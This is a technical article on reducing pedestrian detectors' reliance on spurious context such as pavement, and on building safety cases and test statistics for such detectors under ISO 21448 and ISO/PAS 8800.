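Developers who find that a detector relies on pavement can retrain it on images in which pavement and pedestrians are no longer correlated. They can also keep the same images and change the loss, the error score that training minimises, so that errors on pedestrians shown without pavement count for more. Another option is to penalise the detector whenever its heat map highlights the pavement.

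### Breaking the link in the images

In the made-up training set from the first section, pavement lay behind 95% of the pedestrian boxes and 20% of the other boxes. Suppose a developer moves some of the pedestrians onto random backgrounds, 20% of which show pavement. The last two columns give the resulting probabilities for the clear figure on the motorway and the half-hidden pedestrian on the pavement, both from that section.

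| Pedestrians moved | Likelihood ratio, pavement | Likelihood ratio, no pavement | Clear figure, motorway | Half-hidden, pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| One in ten | 4.38 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Half | 2.88 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Moving one pedestrian in ten is enough for an ideal detector to find both people at a threshold of 0.5. If the developer moves every pedestrian, pavement no longer provides evidence that a pedestrian is present, so the detector misses the half-hidden one.

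The calculation assumes that moved pedestrians look exactly like the others. But pasting a person onto a new background leaves an edge that the detector can learn to use as a shortcut, as explained in the section on synthetic images. Swapping the background behind a person leaves the same kind of edge, and often traces of inpainting around it.

Removing pedestrians from training images adds examples of pavement without people, so it mainly teaches the detector not to label bins and signposts there as pedestrians. But it leaves an inpainted patch wherever someone stood, and a detector that learns to recognise these patches can get the examples right without learning anything about pavement.

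### Removing objects from photographs

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed objects from images to measure and reduce models' dependence on context. They erased one object at a time along its annotated outline and filled the hole with an inpainting network. They did not remove objects covering 30% or more of the image, because the network could not fill such large holes well.

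Shetty and colleagues began with a classifier that lists the objects in COCO photographs. If a picture shows a keyboard and a monitor, the classifier's score for "keyboard" should be higher with the monitor erased than with the keyboard erased. In one picture, the keyboard score was 1.99 with the monitors erased and 4.67 with the keyboard erased. They counted a violation whenever an object's score was higher with that object erased than with some other object erased. This happened in 34% of cases on average, and in over 90% for computer mice, although the classifier's average precision for mice was 0.88.

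They then retrained the classifier in two ways. The first added images with a randomly chosen object erased. The second added these images too, and also penalised each violation by the size of the difference between the two scores.

| Training images | Mean AP, all test images | Mean AP, images with one object | Violations | Mean AP, unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.62 | 34% | 0.50 |
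| With random removal | 0.61 | 0.65 | 32% | 0.54 |
| With removal and penalty | 0.60 | 0.63 | 25% | 0.52 |

The penalty produced the fewest violations, as expected, because training minimised them directly. Random removal did better on the unusual scenes, such as a dog riding a bike. These scenes are better evidence because they are real photographs with no inpainting.

Shetty and colleagues also tested a segmentation network on ADE20k, a set of varied everyday scenes. Erasing a car noticeably changed the network's outline of the road in 21% of images and of the pavement in 22%. The network had apparently learned to use cars to tell the two apart. After training with object removal, erasing any one object affected the road in at most 9% of images and the pavement in at most 14%. Results on unedited photographs were more modest:

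| IoU on unedited photographs | Road, cars present | Road, no cars | Pavement, cars present | Pavement, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| With object removal | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Segmentation scores for pavement rose 6 points in scenes without cars and fell 2 points in scenes with cars. Most of the gap between the two remained, perhaps because scenes without cars are harder to segment for other reasons.

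The choice of objects to erase also mattered. Random removal, which had worked for the classifier, lowered the segmentation network's mean IoU from 0.377 to 0.320 because it often erased beds and sofas too large to inpaint well. The best version mostly erased classes the network already segmented well, and reached a mean IoU of 0.385.

A smaller experiment with only cars, roads and pavements gave results that are hard to reconcile. When the network was trained on all the images, object removal lowered the score on scenes containing several of these classes from 0.797 to 0.754. When it was trained on only part of the images, object removal raised the score on the same scenes from 0.713 to 0.86. With object removal, the network trained on less data therefore did much better, a result that Shetty and colleagues call surprising but do not explain.

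### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Erasing or moving objects requires outlines, which take a lot of work to draw. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reduces this work by training a small network to separate objects from backgrounds. An annotator marks which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the object in a few hundred images. For one dataset, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours. The trained network then separates objects from backgrounds in the remaining images, and another network fills the holes left in the backgrounds. Finally, the software rotates, resizes and shifts each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

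The Spurious Vehicles benchmark contains 4,096 generated images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. In the training images, two of the vehicle types appear only in two of the settings, and the other two types appear only in the remaining settings. The pairs swap settings in the test images. A classifier that used only the setting would therefore always be wrong on the test images, compared with 25% accuracy for random guessing.

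A classifier with ordinary training was right 37.9% of the time, but only 9.5% of the time for the worst combination of vehicle and setting. Background swapping raised these figures to 95.3% and 87.2%. Stronger versions of common image distortions, such as mixing two pictures, made the classifier worse than guessing, at 11.8%.

Separating the object from the background accurately matters more than filling the holes realistically. In tests on bird pictures, accuracy fell sharply when the grid labels left out squares that the bird only partly covered, because pieces of the bird could then stay in the background. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour instead of a realistic background lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

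These results come from classifying synthetic images and may not carry over to detection. Every training picture contains one pasted vehicle, so a paste edge doesn't help a classifier identify the vehicle's type. A detector also has to locate the vehicle, and the edge would mark exactly where the box should go. Roder and Schweighofer warn that objects in implausible places could cause new failures in safety-critical uses.

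### Giving the exceptions more weight

If the training set already contains some pedestrians without pavement, a developer can make them count for more. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sorts the training examples into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss in group *g*. Suppose 95% of pedestrians have pavement behind them, and training could arrive at either of two rules:

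| Rule | Loss with pavement | Loss without pavement | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on pavement | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.195 | 2.00 |
| Relies on the body | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.305 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training favours the pavement rule because it minimises the average loss, whereas group DRO favours the body rule. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) implements group DRO by keeping a weight for each group and raising it exponentially with the group's loss. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the network follows the pavement rule, giving the two groups losses of 0.1 and 2. One update with a step size of 1 multiplies the weights by e^0.1 and e^2, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.13 and 0.87.

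Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can fail in large networks. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no training loss in any group, so there is little left to reduce in the worst one. In a test on photographs of faces, group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. Group DRO worked once they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more than usual or by stopping training early.

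The main image test was Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water and land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. With tuned settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Sampling every group equally often reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy and 95.1% average accuracy, so most of the worst-group gain does not require the more complicated method.

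Last-layer retraining takes less computation. The developer trains the network as usual, then retrains only its final layer on a set with the same number of examples from each group. This assumes that the network has already learned useful features of the object but gives the background too much weight, much as Mummadi and colleagues inferred for shape and texture. A variant that doesn't need group labels gives more weight to examples the first network got wrong, assuming that most of them are exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background.

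Roder and Schweighofer compared these methods with their own:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, no exceptions in training | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 9.5 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 4.8 |
| Last layer, group labels | 90.7 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| Last layer, no group labels | 78.6 | 22.2 | 0.1 |
| Background swapping | about 93 | 92.2 | 87.2 |

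When the training set contained no birds on the "wrong" background, reweighting had no such images to give more weight to and did worse than ordinary training. The same would happen with driving footage in which every pedestrian is on or beside a pavement. The developer would then need new images, real or edited.

Group DRO scored about 9 points lower on Waterbirds in Roder and Schweighofer's study than in Sagawa and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary accuracy to decide when to stop training, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy. If so, group labels are important for choosing the final model as well as for training it.

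### What is a group in a street scene?

All these classifiers assign one group to each image, but a street image may show eleven pedestrians on the pavement and one on the carriageway. If a developer puts the whole image in the "no pavement" group and gives it ten times the weight, the eleven pedestrians on the pavement gain as much weight as the one on the carriageway.

The developer could instead assign a group to each box, as Wilson and colleagues did when they gave extra weight to darker-skinned people. Boxes without a pedestrian need groups too. Otherwise, the detector could reduce its loss on people who appear without pavement by falsely detecting people on empty asphalt. Someone also has to decide which group a person standing on the kerb belongs to.

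A segmentation network could provide the labels by measuring how much pavement surrounds each box. However, Shetty and colleagues' network was much worse at finding pavement in scenes without cars, so its labels would be least reliable there. The detector's own errors could be used instead, but detectors often miss people who are small, hidden or badly labelled, so the extra weight would go to many cases unrelated to pavement.

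Last-layer retraining has a further problem in detectors, which have several final layers. *ContextShift* presents evidence that unfamiliar backgrounds mainly prevent candidate boxes from forming. If so, retraining only the layer that classifies candidates would not recover the missing ones. In Faster R-CNN, the developer would also have to retrain the stage that proposes candidates.

### Penalising the heat map

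Explanation-guided training adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is high when a heat map highlights pixels outside the object, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Penalising a detector for highlighting pavement is meant to stop it from using pavement to detect objects.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this hope on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They added one of three shortcuts to the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a background that usually appeared with the class, or a colour tint over the whole picture. They then tested the classifiers on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the class.

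Two of their methods changed the heat map directly, by penalising importance outside the object or by matching the map to the object's outline. These increased the share of importance on the object by up to 14 points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method added copies of the training images with everything outside the object's outline masked. This improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the classifier rely more on the object, although its heat maps improved less.

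Even these gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned λ for accuracy on the same kind of shortcut-free test images they used for the reported results, while the ordinary classifier had no such setting to tune.

A penalty on the heat map mostly improves how the map looks, so a developer who then checked the detector with the same kind of map would probably see an improvement even if the detector still relied on pavement. Masking the background worked better, except against the colour tint, which also covers the object. For the same reason, masking would probably not help against camera traces.

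Heat maps can also help choose what to hide during training. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds the regions whose removal pushes a classifier towards a wrong class, blurs or fills them, and trains on the altered images with their original labels. For a CLIP model, the paper reports gains of 5.7 points on ImageNet and 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, a variant with a different mix of images. The method hides parts of the object as well as the background, so it mainly trains a model to classify images correctly when the cue it relies on most is missing.

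### What does discarding context cost?

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) measured both sides of the trade-off for image classifiers. In their training images, skis appeared with a person 2,209 times and without one only 29 times. They tried two ways to separate an object from the things it usually appears with, one of which penalises overlap between the heat maps for "ski" and "person".

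The second method splits the network's final features into two halves. Training uses both halves when skis appear with a person. When skis appear alone, it replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the weights on the first half, so the first half has to represent skis without people. The method also multiplies the weight of the rare images by the square root of the ratio between the two counts, which for skis is √(2,209/29), or about 8.7.

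| Training method | Mean AP, object without its usual companion | Mean AP, object with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Discard images showing both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Ten times the weight on exceptions | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Penalise heat-map overlap | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Giving the exceptions ten times the weight improved performance on them most, but lowered performance on typical images by 5.4 points. Splitting the features achieved most of that improvement with almost no loss on typical images, probably because the network could still use context when it was present. The equivalent for a pedestrian detector would be to count pavement as evidence for a person without counting its absence as evidence against one. The detector would find both a clearly visible person on a motorway and a half-hidden one on a pavement, but it would also raise more false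 alarms away from pavements.

The advantage of splitting features may not be robust. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) repeated the method on animal attributes, such as "white" and "ground". When an attribute appeared without its companion, the original scores averaged 21.0 with ordinary training and 22.6 with split features over 16 pairs of attributes. In the replication, the averages were 21.1 and 20.8. Most of the original gain came from two pairs, and neither improved in the replication. The replication does not directly contradict the table above, because it tested attributes rather than objects.

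None of these results includes separate scores for people who are small, half-hidden or filmed at night, for whom context should matter most. An average over all pedestrians could hide a loss in these cases, since the same training may improve detection of large, clearly visible people. Singh and colleagues mention that both their split-feature classifier and the ordinary one often failed when an object without its usual context was very small or badly lit. Borji found that small objects became much harder to detect on a white background, which also suggests that detectors need context to find them, though the unfamiliar background may have contributed.

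None of the studies describing the remedies above tested them on a driving detector. *ContextShift* retrained a detector on images with swapped backgrounds and found small gains, but it used everyday photographs. Wilson and colleagues applied reweighting to driving detectors, and Michaelis and colleagues applied stylised training, but neither method was meant to reduce reliance on context.

Prakash and colleagues came closest to testing the value of context on the road when they compared training on plausible street layouts with training on randomly placed cars. But they tested on KITTI, where nearly all the cars are on ordinary streets and context helps. The experiment therefore measured how much worse a detector performs when training destroys context, but didn't test whether such training might help it detect cars in unusual places.

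## Can a safety case show that a detector is free of spurious cues?

A developer who has retrained a detector to rely less on pavement must still convince others that it is safe enough to use. Carmakers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case cannot show that a detector is free of spurious cues, because nobody can list every cue the detector might have learned. It can support a narrower claim, for example that removing the pavement from images makes the detector miss fewer than 1% of the pedestrians it would otherwise find.

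### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 and describes such a case as a top-level claim, an argument for it, the evidence for the argument, and a list of explicit assumptions. Engineers often draw the case as a tree. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a common notation in which the top claim splits into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly.

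For example, the top claim might be that a car brakes in time for pedestrians wherever it is allowed to drive. One smaller claim would be that its detector finds pedestrians with no pavement behind them. The evidence could be a test on edited images, and one assumption would be that the detector reacts to edited asphalt as it would to a real motorway.

A safety case can easily omit an assumption it needs. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, wrote an assurance case for a processing step that compensates for imprecise pedestrian boxes. When they translated the argument into formal logic and ran a theorem prover on it, they found that it needed claims they had not stated.

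### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. The cause is a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or an element that does not perform well enough. A triggering condition is something in the scene that turns this insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. In these terms, a detector's reliance on pavement is a functional insufficiency, a person on a motorway is the triggering condition, and the car's failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour.

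Under the standard, developers test known hazardous scenarios directly, then explore further driving situations to find unknown ones and estimate the likelihood of those that remain unknown. A scenario involving a spurious cue counts as known only if someone already suspects the cue.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI components. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. ISO therefore focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Because it prescribes no pavement test, a carmaker has to choose its own tests and argue that they are enough.

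The published scopes of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention spurious correlations. The detailed contents list in ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has no heading on them, although the text under other headings may cover them. The closest headings are "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features", all in an annex on development measures. Both documents are current, but ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

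*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Without such a target, a developer can't tell whether it is acceptable for the detector to lose 1% of pedestrians when the pavement is missing. BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), a worked example for an object detector, to show how the standard's steps fit together.

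### Nine safety concerns

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, listed nine concerns about neural networks in vehicle perception and ten ways to reduce them. The researchers, who worked at the car supplier Bosch, start from the observation that networks learn correlations instead of causal relationships. None of their nine concerns is specifically about spurious cues, but four cover part of the problem:

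| Concern | Example with pavement | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The data do not match the real world | Few training images show people away from pavements | Planned data collection and targeted tests |
| Nobody can follow how the network decides | Its weights do not reveal that it uses pavement | Heat maps and more interpretable outputs |
| Test data are too similar to training data | Both come from the same streets | Rules for splitting the data |
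| Scores ignore safety | An average hides the misses on motorways | Scores that count only relevant errors |

They list only heat maps and interpretable outputs as remedies for the second concern. They add that these methods cannot provide an analytical safety evaluation, and that developers would first have to show that the methods are trustworthy. This part of a safety case would be weak, because heat maps were poor at revealing unknown cues in the experiments described earlier.

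Willers and colleagues also leave open when a developer has done enough to address a concern, since the right threshold often can't be calculated. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) later refined and extended such lists to fourteen concerns, but its main aim was to organise the problems to guide work on solutions.

The German government partly funded Willers and colleagues through KI Absicherung, a project on safeguarding AI perception for automated driving. Another study from the project produced evidence on the last concern in the table, scores that don't account for safety.

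### Which misses matter for safety?

Willers and colleagues point out that a car travelling at 30 km/h doesn't need to detect a pedestrian 500 m away, yet ordinary scores count that miss like any other. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, therefore sorted the pedestrians in the CityPersons test images into categories. Three of these are for people partly hidden by objects, by other people, or by both. The researchers divided the clearly visible people into foreground and background, using the distance an automatic emergency brake needs:

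distance = 2 m + 4 m + v² / (2μg) + v × t

The 2 m is a safety margin, and the 4 m is the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. The speed is v, the friction coefficient μ is 0.3, g is gravitational acceleration, and the processing time t is 0.4 seconds. At 30 km/h, the last two terms are 12 m and 4 m, rounded up, which brings the total to 22 m. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high in these images, so pedestrians counted as foreground if they were clearly visible and at least that high. Only 348 of the 2,549 labelled pedestrians met both criteria.

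They also sorted false alarms into three kinds. A scale error has the right centre but the wrong size, a localisation error lies close to a pedestrian, and a ghost detection is unrelated to any pedestrian. These categories help separate the effects of different cues. A detector that reports a bin as a pedestrian because the bin stands on a pavement produces a ghost detection. One that draws the usual narrow box in the middle of a wheelchair user makes a scale error, which shows that it responded to the person.

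Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 with each of four feature extractors. The table gives the average miss rate (%) over a range of confidence thresholds. In the last column, those thresholds are based on the number of ghost detections instead of all false alarms.

| Feature extractor | Usual benchmark | Foreground | Foreground, ghost detections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
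| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

FPN-ResNet-50 was worst on the usual benchmark but second best on pedestrians in the foreground. Some of the differences between detectors are no larger than the variation between training runs, but a carmaker that chose by the benchmark alone could still reject a detector that does well on the people closest to the car.

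The 190-pixel limit applies only at 30 km/h. At 100 km/h, the same formula gives a distance of 150 m, at which a pedestrian would be about 28 pixels high. The distant pedestrian on the motorway would count as background under the 190-pixel limit, although a car at motorway speed would already have to brake. A safety case for motorways therefore has to use a foreground limit recalculated for motorway speeds.

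With the confidence threshold lowered to 0.01, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 foreground pedestrians, and the other seven missed one each. But even the best detector produced about one ghost detection for every two images at the highest threshold that kept its foreground misses to a minimum. Finding all 348 pedestrians is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers had used the same test images to choose each detector's final version and threshold.

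### A published safety case for emergency braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, a simulator-only emergency braking system for country roads. The safety case follows ISO 21448, which was still in preparation, and AMLAS, a University of York procedure that specifies 34 items of evidence, from requirements to test logs.

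In SMIRK, radar first detects an object. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the camera-based detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A further check, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for an animal or a traffic cone.

Two of the requirements limit missed pedestrians. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss any given pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image.

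Suppose a detector relies on a cue that 5% of pedestrians lack. If it misses all of these people and 1% of the others, its overall miss rate is just under 6%, which meets the first requirement. It fails the second because a cue that is missing in one image is usually missing in the next, so the detector misses the same people in all five images. The sequence requirement is therefore much better at exposing shortcuts. But if only 0.5% of pedestrians lacked the cue, the detector would meet both requirements even though it missed all of those pedestrians.

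The safety cage could make such misses more common by rejecting a correct detection, since a pedestrian in unfamiliar surroundings may look unlike the training data. This risk depends on how strongly the background affects the cage's decision, which a tester could check with the same edited images used for the detector.

Borg and colleagues warn that using a simulator particularly limits the value of their negative examples, the images of things other than pedestrians. These images are weak evidence that the detector would not trigger braking for a real bin. The simulator produced both the training and test images, so the tests could not reveal reliance on rendering artifacts. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

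### A sample argument about named cues

A safety case for a car that drives in cities and on motorways could make the following claim. For each cue on a list, removing the cue makes the detector lose fewer than 1% of the clearly visible pedestrians within braking distance. The experiments described in earlier sections suggest six cues to begin with:

| Cue | Edit that removes it |
|---|---|
| Pavement behind the person | Replace it with motorway asphalt |
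| Usual height in the image | Shift the whole picture up or down |
| Ordinary clothing | Repaint it with an unusual pattern |
| Walking posture | Change only the posture in a simulator |
| Stop signs and other street objects nearby | Fill in the area where they stood |
| Traces of one camera | Apply the compression and sharpening of another |

The test results, each compared with a control edit, would be the main evidence. The developer can add that training included images with swapped backgrounds, which gives a reason to expect good results on unfamiliar backgrounds. In that case, the test images need to come from different editing software than the training images, because the detector could otherwise pass by relying on traces the software leaves.

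Checks that a detector uses body parts can only supplement other evidence in the safety case, since a detector can use legs and still miss a person because there is no pavement. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) examines how to combine different kinds of evidence to show that a system meets quantitative targets.

Finally, the safety case should state the remaining doubt plainly. The detector may rely on cues not on the list, and it may fail when two listed cues are missing together even if it copes when only one is missing. Six cues form 15 pairs, so testing every pair would take two and a half times as many edits as testing each cue alone.

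### How many image pairs does the claim need?

Suppose a tester takes pedestrians the detector found in the original images, removes the pavement, and counts how many it loses. If the true loss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no loss in *n* independent pairs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a loss rate of 1% and 300 pairs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no loss in 300 pairs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of pairs, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs for each cue. Every loss raises the number needed:

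| Losses observed | Pairs needed for a 1% limit | Pairs needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A 95% confidence level also leaves a 5% risk of error for each cue. With six cues, the risk that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 30%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the tester needs about 480 pairs without a loss for each cue.

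Seeing no loss at all is unlikely in practice. In the earlier example of 1,000 edited images, the control edit alone lost 30 pedestrians. The tester then has to compare the images without the cue to the control images and set a limit on the net difference. Suppose the detector's results differ between the two versions for 5% of the pedestrians, equally often in each direction. The upper limit on the net loss, again with 95% confidence, is

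1.645 × √(0.05 / n)

This falls to 1% at about 1,350 pairs and to 0.1% at about 135,000. The tester could avoid this noise by using only pedestrians whom the detector found with high confidence, but the claim would then cover only those pedestrians, whose detection is least likely to depend on pavement.

### When test images are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each pair is independent. Pairs from driving footage rarely are, because consecutive frames show the same person in front of the same wall. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways that datasets lose independence: developers put neighbouring frames of a video into both the training and test sets, or record everything on the same streets in the same weather.

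Similar images within the test set weaken the statistics as well. If *m* images come from each clip and their results have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of pairs is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 300 pairs come from 30 clips, ten from each, and pairs within a clip have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is only about 55. No loss in the 300 pairs would then support an upper limit of about 5% instead of 1%. The simplest remedy is to take one pedestrian from each clip and spread the clips over many places and days.

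### Edited images and real motorways

Willers and colleagues warn that results on artificial data are reliable only if the data have been shown to be valid, and that images that look realistic to people may still differ from real ones at the pixel level. A city photograph edited to surround a pedestrian with asphalt instead of pavement would also differ from a real motorway scene in the light, the guard rails and the movement of the car.

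A set of edited images also doesn't match the proportions found in real traffic, so a loss rate measured on it isn't a miss rate for driving. To estimate the effect on the miss rate, the developer has to know how often the cue is missing on the road. If 2% of the pedestrians in the operating area have no pavement behind them, a loss rate of 1% adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Even that small an increase could matter, because these pedestrians are on motorways, where a collision is most likely to kill.

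A small set of real photographs can test the assumption that the edits are realistic. Photographs of road workers, stranded drivers and dummies on a closed track can show pedestrians with no pavement in the scene. If the detector found all 60 pedestrians in such photographs, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5%. This is much looser than the limit from the edits, but it does not depend on editing software. If the detector missed ten of the 60, the edit tests would have failed to represent the real scene, whatever their results.

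### Retraining and monitoring

The evidence in a safety case applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues fine-tuned a detector, some of its detection gaps shrank and another grew, so good results for an old version are weak evidence about a new one. This creates a conflict among the mitigations that Willers and colleagues list. They recommend updating networks throughout a vehicle's life because the world changes, but each update voids the earlier tests. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 accordingly includes retraining followed by renewed validation and approval.

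The developer can run the new version on the same edited images with little effort. But if developers also use the failures on those images to improve training, they gradually adapt the detector to those images, and a good result no longer shows how it handles new ones. A set of image pairs that only the testers can see would prevent this, though it also becomes less reliable if its results are used to choose which version to keep.

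Monitoring during operation is meant to catch what the tests missed. Abbaspour and colleagues list three signals that need no labels: a shift in the network's internal features, a change in its confidence, and a separate detector for unfamiliar input. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) formalises the safety case of an automated parking system so that software can calculate confidence in the safety case's claims from operating data.

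None of these signals is well suited to detecting a single missed pedestrian. A detector that produces no box for a person produces no confidence value for that person either. The distant figure from the first section covers 1,000 of the roughly two million pixels in a high-definition image, so it would hardly change the output of a monitor that analyses the whole image. Such a monitor could, however, detect that the car is on a type of road missing from the training data, and the system could then slow down or hand over to the driver.

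### Redundant sensors that share a cue

A second sensor can compensate for a camera's miss only if the system brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only when both do. If radar and camera each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, requiring both raises the miss rate to 9.75%, while requiring only one lowers it to 0.25%. However, requiring both helps prevent false braking, which Borg and colleagues also classify as potentially fatal.

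The figure of 0.25% depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a lidar detector was trained on recordings of the same city streets as the camera detector, and both rely on a pedestrian's surroundings. Both miss the 2% of pedestrians who appear without those surroundings, and each independently misses about 3% of the rest, so each still has a miss rate of 5%. Together they miss 2.1% of pedestrians, more than eight times the rate calculated for independent sensors.

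The tester has to record both sensors at once and count the people whom neither finds, because separate miss rates do not show how often the camera and lidar miss the same person. Editing camera images is not enough, since it leaves the lidar data unchanged. A simulator can remove the pavement for both sensors together, and tests with real pedestrians or dummies on a track would check the simulated results. A sensor whose software was not trained on street scenes, such as a radar that reacts to any solid object ahead, is less likely to share the camera's cue, but such a radar cannot easily distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic cone.
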